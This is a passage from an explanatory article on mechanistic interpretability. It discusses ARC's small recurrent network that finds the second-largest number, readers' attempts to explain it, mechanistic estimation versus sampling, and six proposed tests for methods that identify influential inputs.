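where x is the new number and the prime marks the values after the update. Here is what they do with the sequence 3, 5, 4:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Units 2 + 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Units 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far, as in the running-maximum network, or to 0 if every number is negative. Unit 7 equals how far the newest number is below that maximum. Unit 6 equals the same difference, but leaving out the number just before the newest one. In the last row it is 0, because without the 5 the newest number would be the largest.

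ARC calls this kind of feature a leave-one-out maximum, and found that unit 1 holds another, which ignores the number two places before the newest. The units effectively hold the results of ablations, which are useful because removing a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest. For 3, 5, 4, the maximum without each number in turn is 5, 4 and 5, and the lowest of these, 4, is the second-largest number.

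Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that forms all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 units and is right 99% of the time. But it doesn't explain the trained network, which has only 16 units. ARC could identify the roles of five units because they have few strong connections. Most of the other eleven are more densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built version. The descriptions are also approximate, with larger errors for the more complex units.

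ARC therefore has no good mechanistic estimate of the 95.3%. It has challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling for this network, and says it would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo models a major breakthrough. Sampling is hard to beat here because 10,000 runs take only about 29 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. The resulting estimate is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points.

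### Readers' analyses

Several readers of ARC's post tried to explain the network and shared informal notes on their progress on the forum. In one comment that bears directly on sparse differentiation, Martin Keane reported that the network's accuracy rose to 100% when he set every input except the two largest to zero.

Two of the ten inputs are enough for the right answer, which appears to support the idea, but zero is an imperfect baseline. If the ten numbers come from a bell curve centred on 0, about 1% of sequences have at most one positive number. In those sequences, a zero is larger than at least one of the two numbers kept.

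The bigger problem is that on nearly 5% of full sequences, the network gives a wrong answer that becomes right when only the two largest inputs are kept. In those cases, the two inputs are not enough to produce the network's actual prediction. The other eight inputs must contribute to the mistake, even though a perfect network would ignore them.

A researcher who had only the rule that the two largest numbers decide the answer would estimate an accuracy of 100%. That is 4.7 percentage points too high, about the typical error of an estimate made by running the network on just 20 random sequences. The small influences that a sparse table leaves out determine how often this network fails.

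Keane also studied how the network behaves when all but the two largest inputs are zero. He worked out which ReLU units are active at each step and found that the pattern is quite stable after a large input arrives. With the pattern fixed, the remaining steps reduce to a single linear map. Each pair of positions for the largest and second-largest numbers has its own map, which makes 90 maps for ten positions if the order counts.

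The maps have a fairly simple structure. When the largest number came first, three directions accounted for 94–98% of the variation in the scores. When it came second, a single direction accounted for 87–93%. Keane described the hidden state as moving along a spiral whose angle encodes the position, with a smaller correction that separates the largest number from the second-largest. But the network still relies on nearly all of its 16 units, since he found that removing almost any one of them badly reduced accuracy.

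Another reader modelled the activity of four units as a function of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest arrived. The model fit closely (R² = 0.992), but the reader had not explained how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, asked Keane whether he could turn his argument into a mechanistic estimate, and pointed out that this would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. A set of 90 maps, each with its own activity patterns to check, is also close to the region-by-region approach that ARC rejected for larger networks. The maps describe sequences with eight zeros, on which the network does not make the mistakes that an estimate would have to count.

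### Progress since then

In a later comment, apparently about the AlgZoo networks, Hilton wrote that he could recall no specific effort on them in the previous six months apart from readers' comments. He called that progress "fairly marginal" and said the challenge was not much closer to being solved.

ARC has done better with a different kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied feedforward networks with random weights. They describe each layer's activity by its averages, how pairs of units vary together, and more complex statistics of the same kind. They calculate these layer by layer from the weights, without running the network on any input. For ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the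 computation.

The method doesn't identify influential inputs, so a good mechanistic estimate doesn't need a sparse table. But the method in its current form would not work for the 432-parameter network. Wu and colleagues' theory applies to very wide networks, and this one has only 16 units. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method would also ignore specific complex statistics that training can make important. ARC hopes that hints about a network's structure, updated throughout training, could show which statistics to track.

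Recurrence makes the task harder still. A recurrent network that reads ten numbers unrolls into ten layers that share the same weights. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much more difficult than random feedforward ones, because repeating the same weights makes complicated structure more likely to arise. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the group did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using a network's structure to improve an estimate.

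### Six tests

There is no published standard for sparse differentiation. Of the six tests below, only the last comes from ARC, which proposed it for explanations in general. The other five are inferences from the experiments on gradients, ablation, selection and recurrent states. A working method should:

1. recover the dependencies that researchers have planted in hand-built networks
2. predict the effects of new interventions, on single inputs and on several at once
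3. find sets of inputs that do better than random sets of the same size
4. report alternative sets when they exist
5. lead to a rule that names the influential inputs on new sequences
6. support an estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling

Hand-built networks make useful tests because their designers know what each unit does. ARC's include the two-neuron network and the versions for three and ten numbers. The latch and the running total would test whether a method can handle redundant inputs and resets. The tests should also include a network that computes parity, for which the right list contains every input, because otherwise a method that always returned short lists could score well. Passing these tests would be only a first step, since ARC's trained network was much less tidy than its hand-built one.

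Changing the inputs in new ways would show whether the entries in a table hold beyond the changes used to calculate them. For example, a network may correctly locate the second-largest number in 3, 5, 4 at the third position. Replacing the 3 with 0 doesn't change the answer, so the table may show a zero for the 3. But replacing the 3 with 6 moves the answer to the second position. The method would have to state the range in which the 3 doesn't matter, which here is anything below 4.

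The effect of joint changes is harder to predict. In the same sequence, changing the 5 to 1 moves the answer to the first position, and so does changing the 4 to 2. Making both changes gives 3, 1, 2 and returns the answer to the third position, which can't be predicted by adding the two separate effects.

If the method is supposed to explain the hidden state as well, it should predict what happens when researchers edit that state. The repeat-task networks would be a good test because their tables are nearly the same but their storage differs. Scaled replacement worked in every network, so the test needs edits for which the competing explanations predict different results.

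Comparing the chosen inputs with random sets shows whether the test is too easy to pass. With ten numbers there are 45 possible pairs, so a random pair will be the two largest about 2% of the time. In language, random sets are a weak comparison because the latest words usually matter most, so a method that picks five words should also do better than keeping the last five. That comparison would have been useful for the LSTM saliency maps that favoured late steps whether or not those steps mattered.

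A researcher who saw only one of the alternative sets of inputs might wrongly conclude that the network ignores the rest of the sequence. A method could look for other sets by searching again with a penalty for reusing inputs, as in the study of GPT-2 circuits.

The rule in the fifth test would turn many separate lists into an explanation. Researchers would have to write it down before looking at the new sequences, then check its choices by intervention. For the second-largest task, the rule would be to pick the two largest numbers, but this fails on sequences the network gets wrong, which the rule should also cover. A rule with a separate exception for every failure would only record the results. Surprise accounting is one way to prevent this, because each exception would add to the total.

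For the final test, ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the network's weights to change its accuracy noticeably, estimating the accuracy of many altered copies, and averaging the squared errors. This prevents a method from succeeding through one lucky guess. A better but more demanding option is to average over networks trained from different random starting points. AlgZoo includes five more networks with the same design.

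Someone could also pass the test by training a second model to predict accuracy from the weights. Hilton raised this problem when a reader suggested a contest on trained feedforward networks. Such a predictor could have very low error without explaining anything, so the judges would need to examine the method as well as its results.

### Usefulness without a full explanation

One objection is that the last test is too strict. No method passes it yet for the 432-parameter network, so it can't show which of two imperfect methods is better. It also doesn't measure human understanding. ARC expects that the explanations it is looking for will sometimes be as large as the network, and possibly just as incomprehensible to people. So a method could pass without helping anyone understand the network, and one that fails could still point a researcher to the right input.

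Debugging often requires only that a method identify an input that may have caused a particular error. Suppose a model summarises a contract and gives the wrong deadline. If the method points to a date in an old draft quoted earlier in the input, an engineer can remove that date, rerun the model and see whether the answer changes. The engineer doesn't need to know how often the model makes such mistakes or how its state stored the date. Even a method that is right only half the time could save work, because each suggestion is quick to check.

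ARC similarly concedes that, in its own research, it cares more about applications such as estimating the probability of rare events than about understanding for its own sake. It says that partial success there could bring "pragmatic wins", but those wins would come from better estimates, so this does not directly support influence tables.

The reply is weaker when someone wants assurance that a model will not fail. ARC's main concern is behaviour so rare that testing may never produce an example, and without an example sparse differentiation has no prediction to trace. ARC describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately with about three million runs.

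A method for debugging would also have to find the smaller influences in the unusual cases where the network is wrong, even if that makes the list of inputs longer. In the 432-parameter network, the two largest inputs explain the correct answers, but the mistakes depend on the other eight.
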